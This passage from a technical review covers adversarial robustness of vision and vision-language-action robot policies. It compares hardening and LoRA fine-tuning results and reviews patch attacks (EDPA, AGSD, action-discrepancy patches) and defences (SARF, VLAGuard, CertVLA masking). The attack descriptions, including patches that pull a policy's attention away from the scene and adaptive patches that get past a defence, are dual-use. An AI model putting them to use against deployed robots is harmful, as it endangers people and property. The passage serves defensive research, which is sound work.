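The second term is the loss an attacker adds by moving every value in the image by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It sums over all these values, so tiny gradients add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average gradient magnitude is only 0.001 per value, an attack at 4/255 adds about 2.4 to the loss. A classifier that was almost certain of the right answer would then give it a probability of about 9%.

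Adversarial training lowers both terms. Clean training lowers only the first, and nothing stops the second from growing again as the weights move.

Keeping the update low-rank gives limited protection. For any update Δ, the worst-case gain σ₁(W₀ + Δ) is at most σ₁(W₀) + σ₁(Δ), so the damage to a layer depends on the update's strength, not its rank. Even a rank-1 update can add a strong new axis, like the intruder dimensions in Llama 2.

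### Three orders of hardening and adapting

A developer can harden the model and then teach it the task on clean data, teach it the task and then harden it, or do both together by training on attacked task images. Hardening first takes the least compute if many robots share one model. By the earlier count of multiplications, joint training for ten robots with ten attack steps would take about as much compute as 77 ordinary runs of full fine-tuning. Hardening first would need one adversarial run, probably a long one, and ten ordinary runs.

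Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tested most of these combinations on image classifiers. Their robust starting models were two image transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, adversarially trained on ImageNet with three-step PGD attacks at 4/255. They fine-tuned these and ordinary versions of the same networks with six methods, including linear probing, which trains only the final classifier. Their LoRA runs used rank 16 on the query and value matrices.

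The table gives Swin-B's accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Hua and colleagues trained on 14,649 images from Caltech256, which covers 257 categories.

| Dataset and method | Robust start, clean training | Ordinary start, attacked training | Robust start, attacked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | 98.7 / 0.9 | 87.5 / 51.8 | 93.0 / 59.1 |
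| CIFAR-10, LoRA | 98.5 / 13.5 | 80.6 / 47.7 | 90.0 / 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, linear probing | 90.3 / 21.9 | 42.1 / 1.6 | 84.2 / 37.3 |
| Caltech256, full fine-tuning | 87.9 / 0.2 | 62.7 / 34.8 | 77.4 / 49.1 |
| Caltech256, LoRA | 87.2 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 77.0 / 50.3 |
| Caltech256, linear probing | 85.0 / 47.1 | 25.9 / 0.6 | 81.8 / 54.5 |

Training on clean data after hardening gave the best clean accuracy but, except with linear probing, almost no robustness. LoRA kept more robustness than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 but lost nearly all of it on Caltech256. The test's perturbation limit is twice the one used in the original hardening, so the models may have kept more resistance to smaller perturbations.

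Linear probing on clean data also lost some robustness, although the features stayed the same. On Caltech256, a classifier trained on clean images scored 47.1% under attack, and one trained on attacked images scored 54.5%. With ViT-B the gap was wider, 32.7% against 48.2%. So freezing a robust encoder does not fully preserve robustness. The layers that use its features also have to learn which features an attacker can still change. In a robot policy, those layers are the projector, the language backbone and whatever produces the actions.

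Every method was most robust when it started from a robust model and trained on attacked task images. The experiments don't include a model that learned the whole task on clean data before hardening. The closest variant first trained only the classifier on clean images, on top of a robust network, then adversarially fine-tuned the rest. With LoRA, this variant was 0.5 points less robust on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points less robust on Caltech256 than when the classifier had learned from attacked images.

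### How much a small update needs a robust start

Hua and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient methods fail or do much worse without a robust starting model. Their results support this more strongly for Caltech256 than for CIFAR-10, where LoRA from an ordinary starting model was only 4 points behind full fine-tuning under attack.

The 0.3% for LoRA on Caltech256 is about what random guessing would give, and clean accuracy was just as low, which means the training collapsed. The result is little evidence of whether a rank-16 update could express a robust solution. A curriculum of attacks like DAC-LoRA's might have avoided the collapse.

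Pretraining on much more data did not make up for the lack of hardening. LoRA reached 41.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when it started from an ordinary CLIP encoder, compared with 47.7% from an ordinary ImageNet model of the same size and 56.3% from the robust one. On Caltech256, the CLIP-based model scored 4.86% both with and without an attack, probably because it gave the same answer for every image.

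This seems to contradict AdvCLIP-LoRA, which also started from ordinary CLIP and reached 89.4% accuracy under attack on the similar Caltech101 dataset with four images per class. But the size limit on that attack was only a quarter of the one Hua and colleagues used. AdvCLIP-LoRA also started with a sensible classifier built from CLIP's text embeddings, whereas Hua and colleagues started theirs from random weights. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

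### Starting from a robust classifier

Even in a robust network, a randomly initialized classifier makes errors early in training that send large, badly directed gradients back into the features, which can disturb them before the classifier becomes useful. Hua and colleagues therefore first run linear probing on attacked images, then use the resulting classifier as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning with LoRA or another method. They call this robust linear initialization (RoLI).

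RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.44, averaged over five datasets and four methods. Full fine-tuning gained the most under attack, from 40.0% to 46.3%, while LoRA rose from 42.2% to 44.4%. The effect varied by dataset, with LoRA gaining 7.5 points on Stanford Dogs (dog breeds) but losing 2.9 on CUB200 (bird species).

On some datasets the second stage barely changed accuracy. LoRA with RoLI reached 81.8% clean accuracy and 54.5% under attack on Caltech256, the same as the linear probe it started from. Full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs also ended within 0.2 points of its probe on both measures. Validation had picked very small learning rates for these runs, so the largest gains credited to RoLI come mostly from staying close to a good linear probe.

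Hua and colleagues write that they started both LoRA matrices at zero for RoLI, but LoRA could not have learned from that starting point. It did learn on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack rose from the probe's 37.3% to 58.6%, so one of the matrices presumably started from random values.

Linear probing works when the robust features already suit the new task, and a cheap test on clean images can indicate whether they do. Hua and colleagues compare clean linear probing with clean full fine-tuning:

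$$\mathrm{acc}^{T}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{linear probing})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{full fine-tuning})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full fine-tuning})}$$

They compute the same ratio for accuracy under attack after adversarial training. In the table above, linear probing on Caltech256 is 3% behind on clean images but 11% ahead under attack, while on CIFAR-10 it is 8% behind on clean images and 37% behind under attack. Across 51 trained models, the two ratios had a correlation of 0.896, but the points are not independent because the researchers paired the models in many combinations.

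Inherited robustness also depends on the attack used in the original hardening. Under AutoAttack on Stanford Dogs, the linear probe scored 73.5% at 4/255, the perturbation limit used in pretraining, and 30.9% at 8/255. LoRA trained on attacked images, starting from a random classifier, scored lower at 4/255 (63.3%) and slightly higher at 8/255 (32.4%). A model hardened against faint noise would probably pass on even less protection against an adversarial patch.

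### AutoLoRa: a separate branch for clean images

Joint training has a difficulty of its own, because the clean and adversarial objectives can pull the same weights in different directions. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, compared the two gradients in networks that were learning a new task from a robust start, and found that their cosine similarity was very low. They responded by giving the clean objective its own low-rank branch. Let f_W be the network with its main weights W, and f_{W̄+BA} the same network with the LoRA update added, where the bar means that no gradient reaches W. For a clean image x and its attacked version x̃, the loss is

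$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\bar W+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{W}(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{W}(\tilde x),\,f_{\bar W+BA}(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy with the true class, and KL measures how much two predicted distributions differ. The first term trains the LoRA branch on clean images. The other two train the main weights on attacked images, using the branch's predictions on clean images as an extra target. The branch and the main weights share one classifier.

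The weights of the terms depend on the branch's accuracy s on clean training images, with λ₁ = 1 − s and λ₂ = 6s. As s rises from 30% to 90%, the weight of the clean term falls from 0.7 to 0.1, while the weight of the attacked term rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and that of the matching term from 1.8 to 5.4. Training therefore emphasizes attacked images more as the branch becomes a better teacher. After training, the developer discards the branch and keeps the main weights.

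AutoLoRa trains every main weight and adds a rank-8 branch with about 5% as many weights, so it is not parameter-efficient fine-tuning, despite its name. Xu and colleagues call it "parameter-free" because it needs no manual tuning of learning rates and loss weights.

Xu and colleagues tested AutoLoRa on six image datasets with two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both hardened on ImageNet at 4/255. TWINS, the strongest earlier method, keeps a second, frozen set of normalisation statistics from pretraining. AutoLoRa beat it under AutoAttack at 8/255 on every dataset, by 0.7 to 2.0 points with ResNet-18 and 0.3 to 3.0 with ResNet-50. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points with ResNet-18. For each method, they kept the checkpoint that did best under PGD on the test set, so all the scores are slightly inflated.

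These gains are small but consistent, and they don't seem to come from the learning-rate schedule. When Xu and colleagues added the same schedule to TWINS, its accuracy under attack stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. They did not separate the effect of the extra branch from that of the changing loss weights.

Their test of different starting models is more relevant to robots. On CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training images, AutoLoRa reached 27.2% under PGD from an ordinary start and 32.7% from the robust one. On DTD, a texture dataset with only 2,760 training images, it reached 9.6% from the ordinary start and 27.3% from the robust one, and clean accuracy fell from 48.7% to 26.5% without the robust start. Starting from a model hardened at just 1/255 still gave 24.4% under attack on DTD. Hua and colleagues also found a larger benefit on Caltech256 than on the bigger CIFAR-10. A robust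 start seems to matter most when task data are scarce, as they usually are for a robot with a few dozen demonstrations per task.

### Hardening an encoder once and reusing it

Another way to avoid erosion of robustness is to do no further training after hardening. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hardened CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder and swapped it for the original in LLaVA-1.5-7B, leaving every other weight unchanged. Their method, DAFT, trains the whole encoder without LoRA on attacked photographs from COCO, a dataset of images with human-written captions.

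The loss has two parts. One is FARE's loss, and the other uses captions:

$$\max\big(\cos(z,t^{-})-\cos(z,t^{+})+0.2,\;0\big)$$

Here z is the embedding of the attacked image, t⁺ is the embedding of its own caption, and t⁻ is the embedding of the most similar wrong caption in the batch. If z has a similarity of 0.30 to t⁺ and 0.25 to t⁻, the loss is 0.15, and training continues to widen the gap until it reaches 0.2. The FARE term has a weight of 0.5.

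The table shows LLaVA's scores with each of three encoders. Caption scores are CIDEr, averaged over two datasets, and question scores are percentage accuracy, averaged over four. FARE was also trained on COCO in this comparison.

| Attack limit | Captions, original CLIP | Captions, FARE | Captions, DAFT | Questions, original CLIP | Questions, FARE | Questions, DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
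| No attack | 102.4 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 55.3 | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| 2/255 | 5.9 | 39.2 | 41.5 | 2.5 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| 4/255 | 3.1 | 30.6 | 32.7 | 0.4 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| 8/255 | 1.4 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 16.6 |

Replacing the encoder gave LLaVA most of its robustness without training the language model. DAFT's lead over FARE is only 1 to 2 points, about the size of the sampling error with 1,000 images per dataset, though DAFT leads on most of the datasets. The FARE term, which keeps the features close to the originals, matters more than the caption loss. The average caption score at 2/255 was 39.2 with the FARE term alone and 30.1 with the caption loss alone.

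The researchers do not state plainly whether they optimised the attacks in the main test against each replacement encoder. Their description of some example images suggests that those came from an attack on the original LLaVA. If the main test also used attacks on the original LLaVA, the robust scores would be too high.

Accuracy on clean images dropped considerably, most of all on tasks that depend on detail. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, it fell from 45.3% to 25.2%. A robot that must locate a small part to within a few millimetres may lose accuracy in the same way.

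Replacing the encoder in a robot policy would also be harder. Robot training usually changes the encoder, and OpenVLA did much worse with its encoder frozen. A hardened copy of the general-purpose encoder would lack those changes, so the reference in the FARE term would have to be the policy's own encoder after it had learned the task. The policy would then again have to be adapted first and hardened afterwards. OpenVLA's encoder also includes DINOv2, which has no matching text encoder, so the caption loss could apply only to its SigLIP half. Wang and colleagues leave encoders other than CLIP to future work.

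### RETAIN: interpolating between two sets of weights

Robot researchers have studied a related kind of forgetting, in which a policy learns one task and loses its general abilities. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, propose a very simple remedy called RETAIN. They fine-tune the policy, then mix its weights with the pretrained ones:

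$$\tilde\theta=(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+m\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

Setting m = 0 gives the pretrained policy, and m = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. For a LoRA update Δ, the formula reduces to W₀ + mΔ, so interpolation only requires scaling down the update, without a second copy of the model.

On a real Franka arm, Yadav and colleagues taught a version of π0 to wipe a whiteboard from 50 demonstrations and to put plates in a drying rack from 100. They chose m on one altered scene and tested on two others, with new objects, backgrounds or camera views. Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded 70% to 80% of the time under the demonstration conditions and 30% to 50% in the altered scenes. RETAIN reached more than 60% in the altered plate scenes and close to 80% in the altered whiteboard scenes. It also did about as well as the pretrained policy on 44 other tasks. Each evaluation had only ten attempts,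 scored with partial credit, so the figures are rough.

Yadav and colleagues included LoRA as a baseline because they expected a restricted update to preserve more of the pretrained policy. On the whiteboard task, LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning in the original conditions, and RETAIN clearly beat it in the altered ones. They suggest that LoRA was too constrained to learn the task well, but they don't give its rank or learning rate, so it is hard to know whether better tuning would have helped.

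In simulation, interpolating only the language backbone worked about as well as interpolating everything. The best setting kept 80% of the changes to the backbone and all of the changes to the encoder and action expert. RETAIN also helped more when pretraining was more varied, and it improved success in altered scenes most when the starting policy had learned from the largest collection of robot data.

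RETAIN tests generalisation to ordinary changes, not attacks. Its pretrained policies had no adversarial training, so interpolating towards them could not add robustness to attacks. If the starting policy were hardened, interpolation might recover some of its robustness. The best setting would probably differ, because much of the resistance to manipulated images would be in the encoder, which RETAIN could leave fully fine-tuned without harming generalisation.

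None of these studies builds a VLA policy on a hardened encoder and then adapts it with LoRA, but their results and those from the assembly bench suggest two difficulties. Freezing the encoder would protect its features, but π0 learned little on the bench with its encoder frozen. Adapters trained on clean demonstrations would let the encoder learn the new scene but could undo the hardening, as LoRA did on Caltech256. A developer could add a FARE-style loss on attacked demonstration frames to keep the features stable. This needs no action labels and no passes through the language backbone during the attack, so it would take much less compute than adversarial training of the whole policy.

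## Defending robot policies against adversarial patches

Training a visual encoder to keep its features stable on attacked demonstration frames already works as a defence against adversarial patches. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* introduces one such defence and the attack used to train it, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). The defence can update every weight in the visual encoder, which the paper defines to include the projector, but keeps the language backbone frozen.

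### Matching the clean features

EDPA optimises a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the frame, to push each image tile's feature vector away from its value without the patch. It also optimises the patch to change how similar the tile vectors are to the vectors of the words in the instruction. The attacker needs only the encoder's weights.

In defence training, each iteration improves the patch by one gradient step, pastes it into a batch of demonstration frames and then updates the encoder. Every 1,000 iterations the patch starts again from random noise, so the encoder trains on many patterns at every stage of optimisation instead of adapting to a single finished one. Let E be the encoder in training, E₀ the policy's own encoder before hardening, v a clean frame, and v ⊕ δ the same frame with the patch δ pasted in. The loss is

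$$\tfrac12\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert_2^2+\tfrac12\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term keeps the clean features close to those the language backbone was trained to use, and the second pushes the features toward the same values when a patch is in view. This is essentially FARE's loss with a patch instead of faint noise, and it takes one attack step per update, while PGD training often takes ten.

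The second term also applies to the tiles that the patch covers, so the encoder has to infer their features from the surroundings. This is easy when the patch covers bare table. But the researchers warn that a patch may happen to hide an important object, because the recorded frames do not give the objects' positions, and that this could damage the encoder.

They tested the defence on the OpenVLA policies for the four LIBERO suites, with 500 attempts per suite and three random seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent, converted from the published failure rates. Wang, Han and colleagues designed the action-discrepancy and position-aware patches for OpenVLA.

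| Patch in view | Undefended, average | Defended, Spatial | Defended, Object | Defended, Goal | Defended, Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 77.2 | 51.0 |
| Random noise | 53.3 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 49.8 |
| Position-aware | 2.6 | 53.4 | 56.1 | 31.7 | 13.3 |
| EDPA | 0.0 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| Action-discrepancy | 2.6 | 34.6 | 41.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 |

The training lowered clean success by only about 1.5 points on average and made random patches nearly harmless. It helped a lot against optimised patches on Spatial and Object but little on Long. It was weakest against the action-discrepancy patch, which an attacker optimises through the whole policy. The loss penalises feature errors of the same size equally, but an attacker with the backbone's gradients can look for the small errors that most disturb the action.

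### Attention diverted to the patch

Some small feature errors have large effects because of how the backbone weights the image tiles. For each action token, it computes attention weights that set how much each tile contributes. The weights are exponentials of scores, normalized to add up to one, so a few tiles with high scores can take almost all the weight. In OpenVLA, a 50-pixel patch covers the area of about 13 of the 256 tiles. If all scores are equal, the patch receives 5% of the attention. Raising the scores of its tiles by 5 increases its share to 89%, which leaves 11% for the rest of the image, including the gripper and the target object.

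Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, built Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), an attack that optimises a patch to draw attention from the action tokens and disturb the features much as EDPA does. Under this attack, OpenVLA failed every attempt, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in at most 6.4% of attempts on any suite, and π0 succeeded in 20% to 51%.

Their defence, structure-aware robust fine-tuning (SARF), trains every weight of the visual encoder and freezes the backbone and the part that outputs actions. A frozen copy of the policy, the teacher, processes the clean frame, while the copy in training, the student, processes the patched one. The main loss compares their attention:

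$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{H\,|Q|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q\in Q}D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P_T^{(h)}(\cdot\,|\,q)\,\big\|\,P_S^{(h)}(\cdot\,|\,q)\big)$$

Q is the set of action tokens, H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention computations), and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's attention weights over the image tiles. D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and about 0.69 when they put their weight on entirely different tiles. A second loss keeps each tile's feature vector pointing in the same direction as the teacher's. A third preserves the similarities between pairs of tiles, mainly counting the tiles that the instruction's words attend to. The weights of the three losses are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3.

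SARF training needs far more computation per step than EDPA training. Although SARF changes only the encoder, its attention loss sits inside the language backbone, so the gradient must pass back through billions of frozen weights. Neither defence slows the robot down after training.

The next table shows success rates for OpenVLA, averaged over the four suites, from the SARF experiments.

| Patch in view | Undefended | EDPA training | SARF |
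|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 73.3 | 76.5 |
| Random noise | 50.5 | 72.9 | 75.4 |
| Position-aware | 2.6 | 38.6 | 74.0 |
| Action-discrepancy | 2.7 | 21.7 | 73.2 |
| EDPA | 0.0 | 34.2 | 72.6 |
| AGSD | 0.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 |

SARF loses at most about 5 points to any patch, and EDPA training gives almost no protection against AGSD. The EDPA-training figures in the first five rows match the original EDPA results to the decimal on every suite, so Zhang and colleagues probably took them from that paper. Only the AGSD row compares the two defences in tests run by the same team.

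Removing one loss at a time shows that most of SARF's protection comes from matching attention. On the Spatial suite, full SARF succeeded in 83.0% of attempts under AGSD. Without the attention loss, success fell to 12.5%, close to the 9.8% reached with EDPA training. Without the feature loss, the policy still succeeded in 62.8% of attempts under attack, but its clean success dropped from 85.6% to 68.4%. The feature loss stops the encoder's features from drifting away from those the backbone learned to use.

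Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, extend SARF to short sequences of four frames. They noticed that a patch that captures attention in one frame tends to hold it in later frames, so they added a loss that compares how the teacher's and student's attention weights change from one frame to the next. VLAGuard trains the same weights as SARF. Under an attack very similar to AGSD, re-optimised against the defended policy, its average success was 74.1%, compared with 71.4% without the new loss. On the Long suite, its success was 48.6%, compared with 43.2% for SARF.

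The extra gain is uncertain. Several numbers in VLAGuard's comparison of losses are identical to SARF's, although SARF's cover only the Spatial suite and VLAGuard's seem to be averages over all four suites. VLAGuard's figures for EDPA training also differ from the original paper's in several places. For example, success on the Object suite under EDPA patches is 0.2% in VLAGuard and 41.4% in the original.

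Both teams also printed their patches and ran a PiPER arm, with 100 attempts per task in each condition. SARF was tested on three tasks and VLAGuard on five.

| Condition | SARF tests | VLAGuard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no patch | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| Undefended, patch | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| EDPA training, patch | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Attention-based defence, patch | 65.0 | 67.4 |

SARF helped most with stacking cubes, the task that requires the most precision. It raised success under attack from 14% to 58%, while the undefended policy reached 66% with no patch. But every policy in these tests faced the same printed patch, so the results do not show how the defended robot would perform against a new patch made to attack it.

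### Patches made for the defended policy

A patch optimised on one set of weights loses strength when the weights change, even if the change was not meant as a defence. In the EDPA paper, patches optimised on each policy's general base model, before fine-tuning on LIBERO, left OpenVLA with 25% success and OpenVLA-OFT with 70%. Patches optimised on the fine-tuned policies left them with 0% and 35%. Ordinary task training therefore added 25 to 35 points of apparent robustness. The paper does not say whether the patches used to test its defence were optimised on the undefended policy, so the defence may look stronger than it is for the same reason.

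Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, measured the difference between fixed and adaptive patch attacks. They mainly study whether a defence learned on some tasks protects policies for others, but they also trained OpenVLA-OFT with the EDPA defence on the same suites they tested. They attacked both of its cameras at once. They optimised the fixed patches on the undefended policy and the adaptive patches on the defended one, using 50,000 steps in each case. Each success rate in the table is based on 500 attempts.

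| Suite | Undefended, no patch | Undefended, patched | Defended, no patch | Defended, fixed patches | Defended, adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 97.2 | 22.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Long | 93.2 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

On Long, the adaptive patches removed more than half of the gain that the defence had shown in the fixed test, compared with about a seventh on Goal. Small errors have more time to accumulate in long tasks, so these tasks probably reveal weaknesses that shorter ones don't. A stronger attack may be possible, because the researchers optimised the patch for each camera separately before combining them.

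Changing the attacker's objective can do more damage than adapting to the defence. The same study trained OpenVLA, which has one camera, with each defence and attacked it with fixed patches. After EDPA training, the policy succeeded in 60.4% of attempts on Goal under EDPA patches but 2.8% under AGSD patches. After SARF training, the figures were 74.6% and 73.0%. On Long, they were 27.6% and 1.0% after EDPA training, and 46.0% and 43.2% after SARF training. An attacker can therefore defeat the EDPA-trained policy without access to it, using a patch made for the undefended policy with a different objective.

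The 60.4% for EDPA training on Goal is hard to reconcile with the 26.1% in the original paper, because the defence, policy and attack should be the same. The results may differ because the original paper's patches were re-optimised and the later study's were not. The encoders were also trained separately, and patch placement may have differed.

In SARF's own evaluation, the defended policy succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on Goal and 43.2% on Long against AGSD patches re-optimised on that policy. Against the fixed patches in the later study, it scored 73.0% and 43.2%. The similar scores may mean that SARF is much more robust than EDPA training, or that the adaptive attack got stuck. If a tile receives a share p of the attention, the slope of that share with respect to the tile's own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.048 at a share of 5% but only 0.001 at 0.1%. Once SARF has driven the attention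 on the patch close to zero, the part of AGSD meant to raise it has almost no gradient to follow.

A more convincing test would optimise an action-discrepancy patch on the SARF-trained policy, since that objective does not depend on first drawing attention to the patch. Zhang and colleagues re-optimised AGSD for SARF, but they do not report doing so for the other attacks, and they leave adaptive attacks by outside teams to future work. Jinquan Zhang and Dongfu Yin co-wrote SARF, VLAGuard and the transfer study, so one group designed the strongest attack and the defence that resists it, and ran most of the comparisons between the two.

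### Losses that a clean score can miss

All these defences keep clean success on LIBERO within a few points of the original, but LIBERO tests only the abilities its tasks require. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a defended robot model that did well on greyscale images but, even without an attack, succeeded in at most 47.5% of real tasks that depended on colour. The undefended model did much better. Adversarial training apparently made the model stop using colour information, perhaps because attackers can easily manipulate colour. The paper's remedy, ChromaGuard, is a form of adversarial training that preserves colour. On a six-joint arm, it reached 97.5% success on colour-dependent tasks without an attack and 92.5% under one.

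*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* cites work by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen (2026), who found a failure called "view collapse" when adversarially training policies with several cameras. The name suggests that the policy ends up relying on too few of its cameras. After EDPA training, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on Long in 86.8% of attempts with a patch in the outside camera and 90.8% with one in the wrist camera. These results cannot rule out view collapse, because a hardened encoder would give similar scores whether or not the policy still used both images. Covering each camera completely, in turn, would be a more direct check.

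### Masking the patch while the robot runs

Testing cannot show that a trained defence resists every patch. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee by hiding parts of the image while the robot runs. They trained no weights for three of their four policies. They fine-tuned the fourth, OpenVLA, to tolerate two masks in the image, but the main text does not specify which weights they updated.

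The controller has a fixed set of square masks, each of which overwrites one region with a constant value. If the masks are M pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, at least one of them completely covers any patch up to M − s + 1 pixels wide. For example, masks 75 pixels wide that start 38 pixels apart cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

Nobody knows in advance where the patch is, so the controller tries the masks in turn. With mask i in place, the policy produces a sequence of actions A_i. The controller then adds each second mask j to get A_ij, and accepts A_i if

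$$\max_{j}\;\frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}}\;\le\;\tau$$

The function d is the average difference between the two action sequences, relative to the range of each action value. Q_ij is the 95th percentile of this difference for the same two masks on clean images. It is set separately for each pair of masks because hiding the gripper changes the actions more than hiding a corner of the table. One of the second masks must cover the patch, which leaves no pixel in the image that the attacker controls. An accepted action is therefore close to what the policy would do with the patch masked, whatever the patch looks like and however well the attacker knows the defence.

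If no mask passes, the controller runs the action sequence with the smallest disagreement found, and the attempt does not count as certified. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over the four LIBERO suites. "Certified" means the attempt succeeded and every decision in it passed the test. The texture attack changes the surface of an object instead of adding a patch.

| Policy | Patch, success | Patch, certified | Texture, success | Texture, certified |
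|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (fine-tuned with masks) | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

These numbers look better than those for SARF, but they come from a different OpenVLA policy. Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned policy succeeded in 94% of attempts under attack, while the ordinary version succeeds in 77% without an attack, so the extra training must have improved the policy's basic ability as well.

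The guarantee also covers only the actions. It extends to the task only if staying close to the patch-free actions is enough to complete it. The allowed difference depends on τ, which Lu and colleagues set from clean attempts. They score each clean attempt by its worst decision and choose τ so that a new clean attempt should fail the test at most half the time. With 99 clean attempts, τ would be the 50th smallest score. A larger τ would certify more attempts but accept actions further from the patch-free ones.

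An attacker cannot fake a certificate but may be able to prevent one. If the mask that covers the patch also hides the object the robot has to grasp, hiding still more of the scene might change the actions so much that no mask passes, and the controller would fall back on an uncertified action. The certified rates were measured on the attacks the researchers ran, so they are not a lower limit for all patches. A printed patch also takes up more of the image as a wrist camera moves towards it, and may eventually become too wide for any mask.

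The method is slower than a trained defence. With a grid of 8 by 8 masks, which Lu and colleagues use in some of their tests, even a decision that passes at the first mask takes 66 runs of the policy. At about six runs a second, the speed in the original OpenVLA tests, each decision takes about 11 seconds unless the controller runs many of them in parallel. Policies that output many actions at once can spread this time over more movement.

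The robot test had only ten attempts per condition. π0.5 succeeded 9 times without a patch and 4 times with one. CertVLA raised the number of successes with a patch to 6, of which 3 were certified, but the two extra successes could easily be chance.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes another defence that requires no training. It compares the camera image with the robot's proprioception (its joint position readings) to detect a patch, locate it and limit its effect. This may suit patches like EDPA's, which tend to look like parts of a robot arm, because seeing an arm where the joint readings place none is evidence that the image is unreliable. The defence assumes that the attacker cannot also tamper with the joint sensors.

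### Could LoRA replace full encoder training?

None of these papers tests a LoRA version of its defence. EDPA training, SARF and VLAGuard all update the full encoder, so there is only indirect evidence on whether a low-rank update would work as well.

LoRA would save only a modest amount of memory and computation, because the defences already train a small part of the policy. In the version of OpenVLA with a single encoder, the encoder has about 428 million of the 7,188 million weights. Adam needs about 5.1 GB for them, nearly all of which LoRA would save. An EDPA iteration needs one attack step, the target features from the original encoder, and an update on both clean and patched frames. By the earlier count, this takes roughly 9N² multiplications per layer for full training and 7N² + 16Nr for LoRA. In a layer of width N = 1,024 at rank r = 32, LoRA would save about 17%. Most of SARF's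 computation is in the frozen backbone, where adapters on the encoder would save nothing.

There are some reasons to expect a low-rank update to work. The encoder already knows the task when hardening starts, so the update has to preserve features rather than learn new ones. This differs from the assembly bench, where rank-32 adapters on π0's encoder did much worse than full training. The EDPA paper suggests that the encoder may have overfitted to the appearance of robot arms. If most patches exploit that weakness, changing a few directions per layer might be enough to correct it. AdvCLIP-LoRA made CLIP far more robust with rank-2 updates, though only against faint noise.

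The evidence against it is at least as strong. In the FullLoRA experiments, plain LoRA was 3 to 8 points less robust than full adversarial training. An attacker who adapts to the defended policy would also look for sensitive directions that the update had not changed, and the drop from 85.2% to 43.8% on Long shows that even a full update leaves many of them. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* divides OpenVLA-OFT's encoder into 53 parameter groups, most of them transformer blocks, and full EDPA training changed 51 of the 53.

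An update can change every layer and still be low-rank within each one, so that count does not show whether a low-rank update would be enough. The singular values of the robustness update would be better evidence, but none of the papers reports them. The truncation test suggested earlier for π0 would also work here. It would keep only the 32 strongest directions of the update in each matrix and test the policy against freshly optimised patches. If the truncated policy resisted them about as well as the full one, rank 32 would be enough in principle, and any remaining failure of LoRA would come from its training.

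LoRA seems most plausible for the mask training in CertVLA. Because the masks are fixed and do not react to the policy, the training resembles adaptation to a changed scene, where LoRA was only 2 to 3 points behind full fine-tuning in the LIBERO experiments of Syed and colleagues. The certificate would hold for any action that passed the test, whichever weights the training changed. A weaker update would only mean fewer certified attempts or lower success.

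For the other defences, a fair comparison would need a learning rate tuned separately for LoRA, adapters on both the attention and MLP layers, and patches optimised against each finished policy. Fixed patches would be a weak test, since EDPA-trained policies already score 96% against them on Goal. It would also need more attempts than these papers used. With 500 attempts per policy and success rates near 45%, the difference between two policies has a margin of error of about 6 points, enough to hide most of the gap that FullLoRA found between plain LoRA and full training.

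## Adapting to changed conditions and what it costs elsewhere

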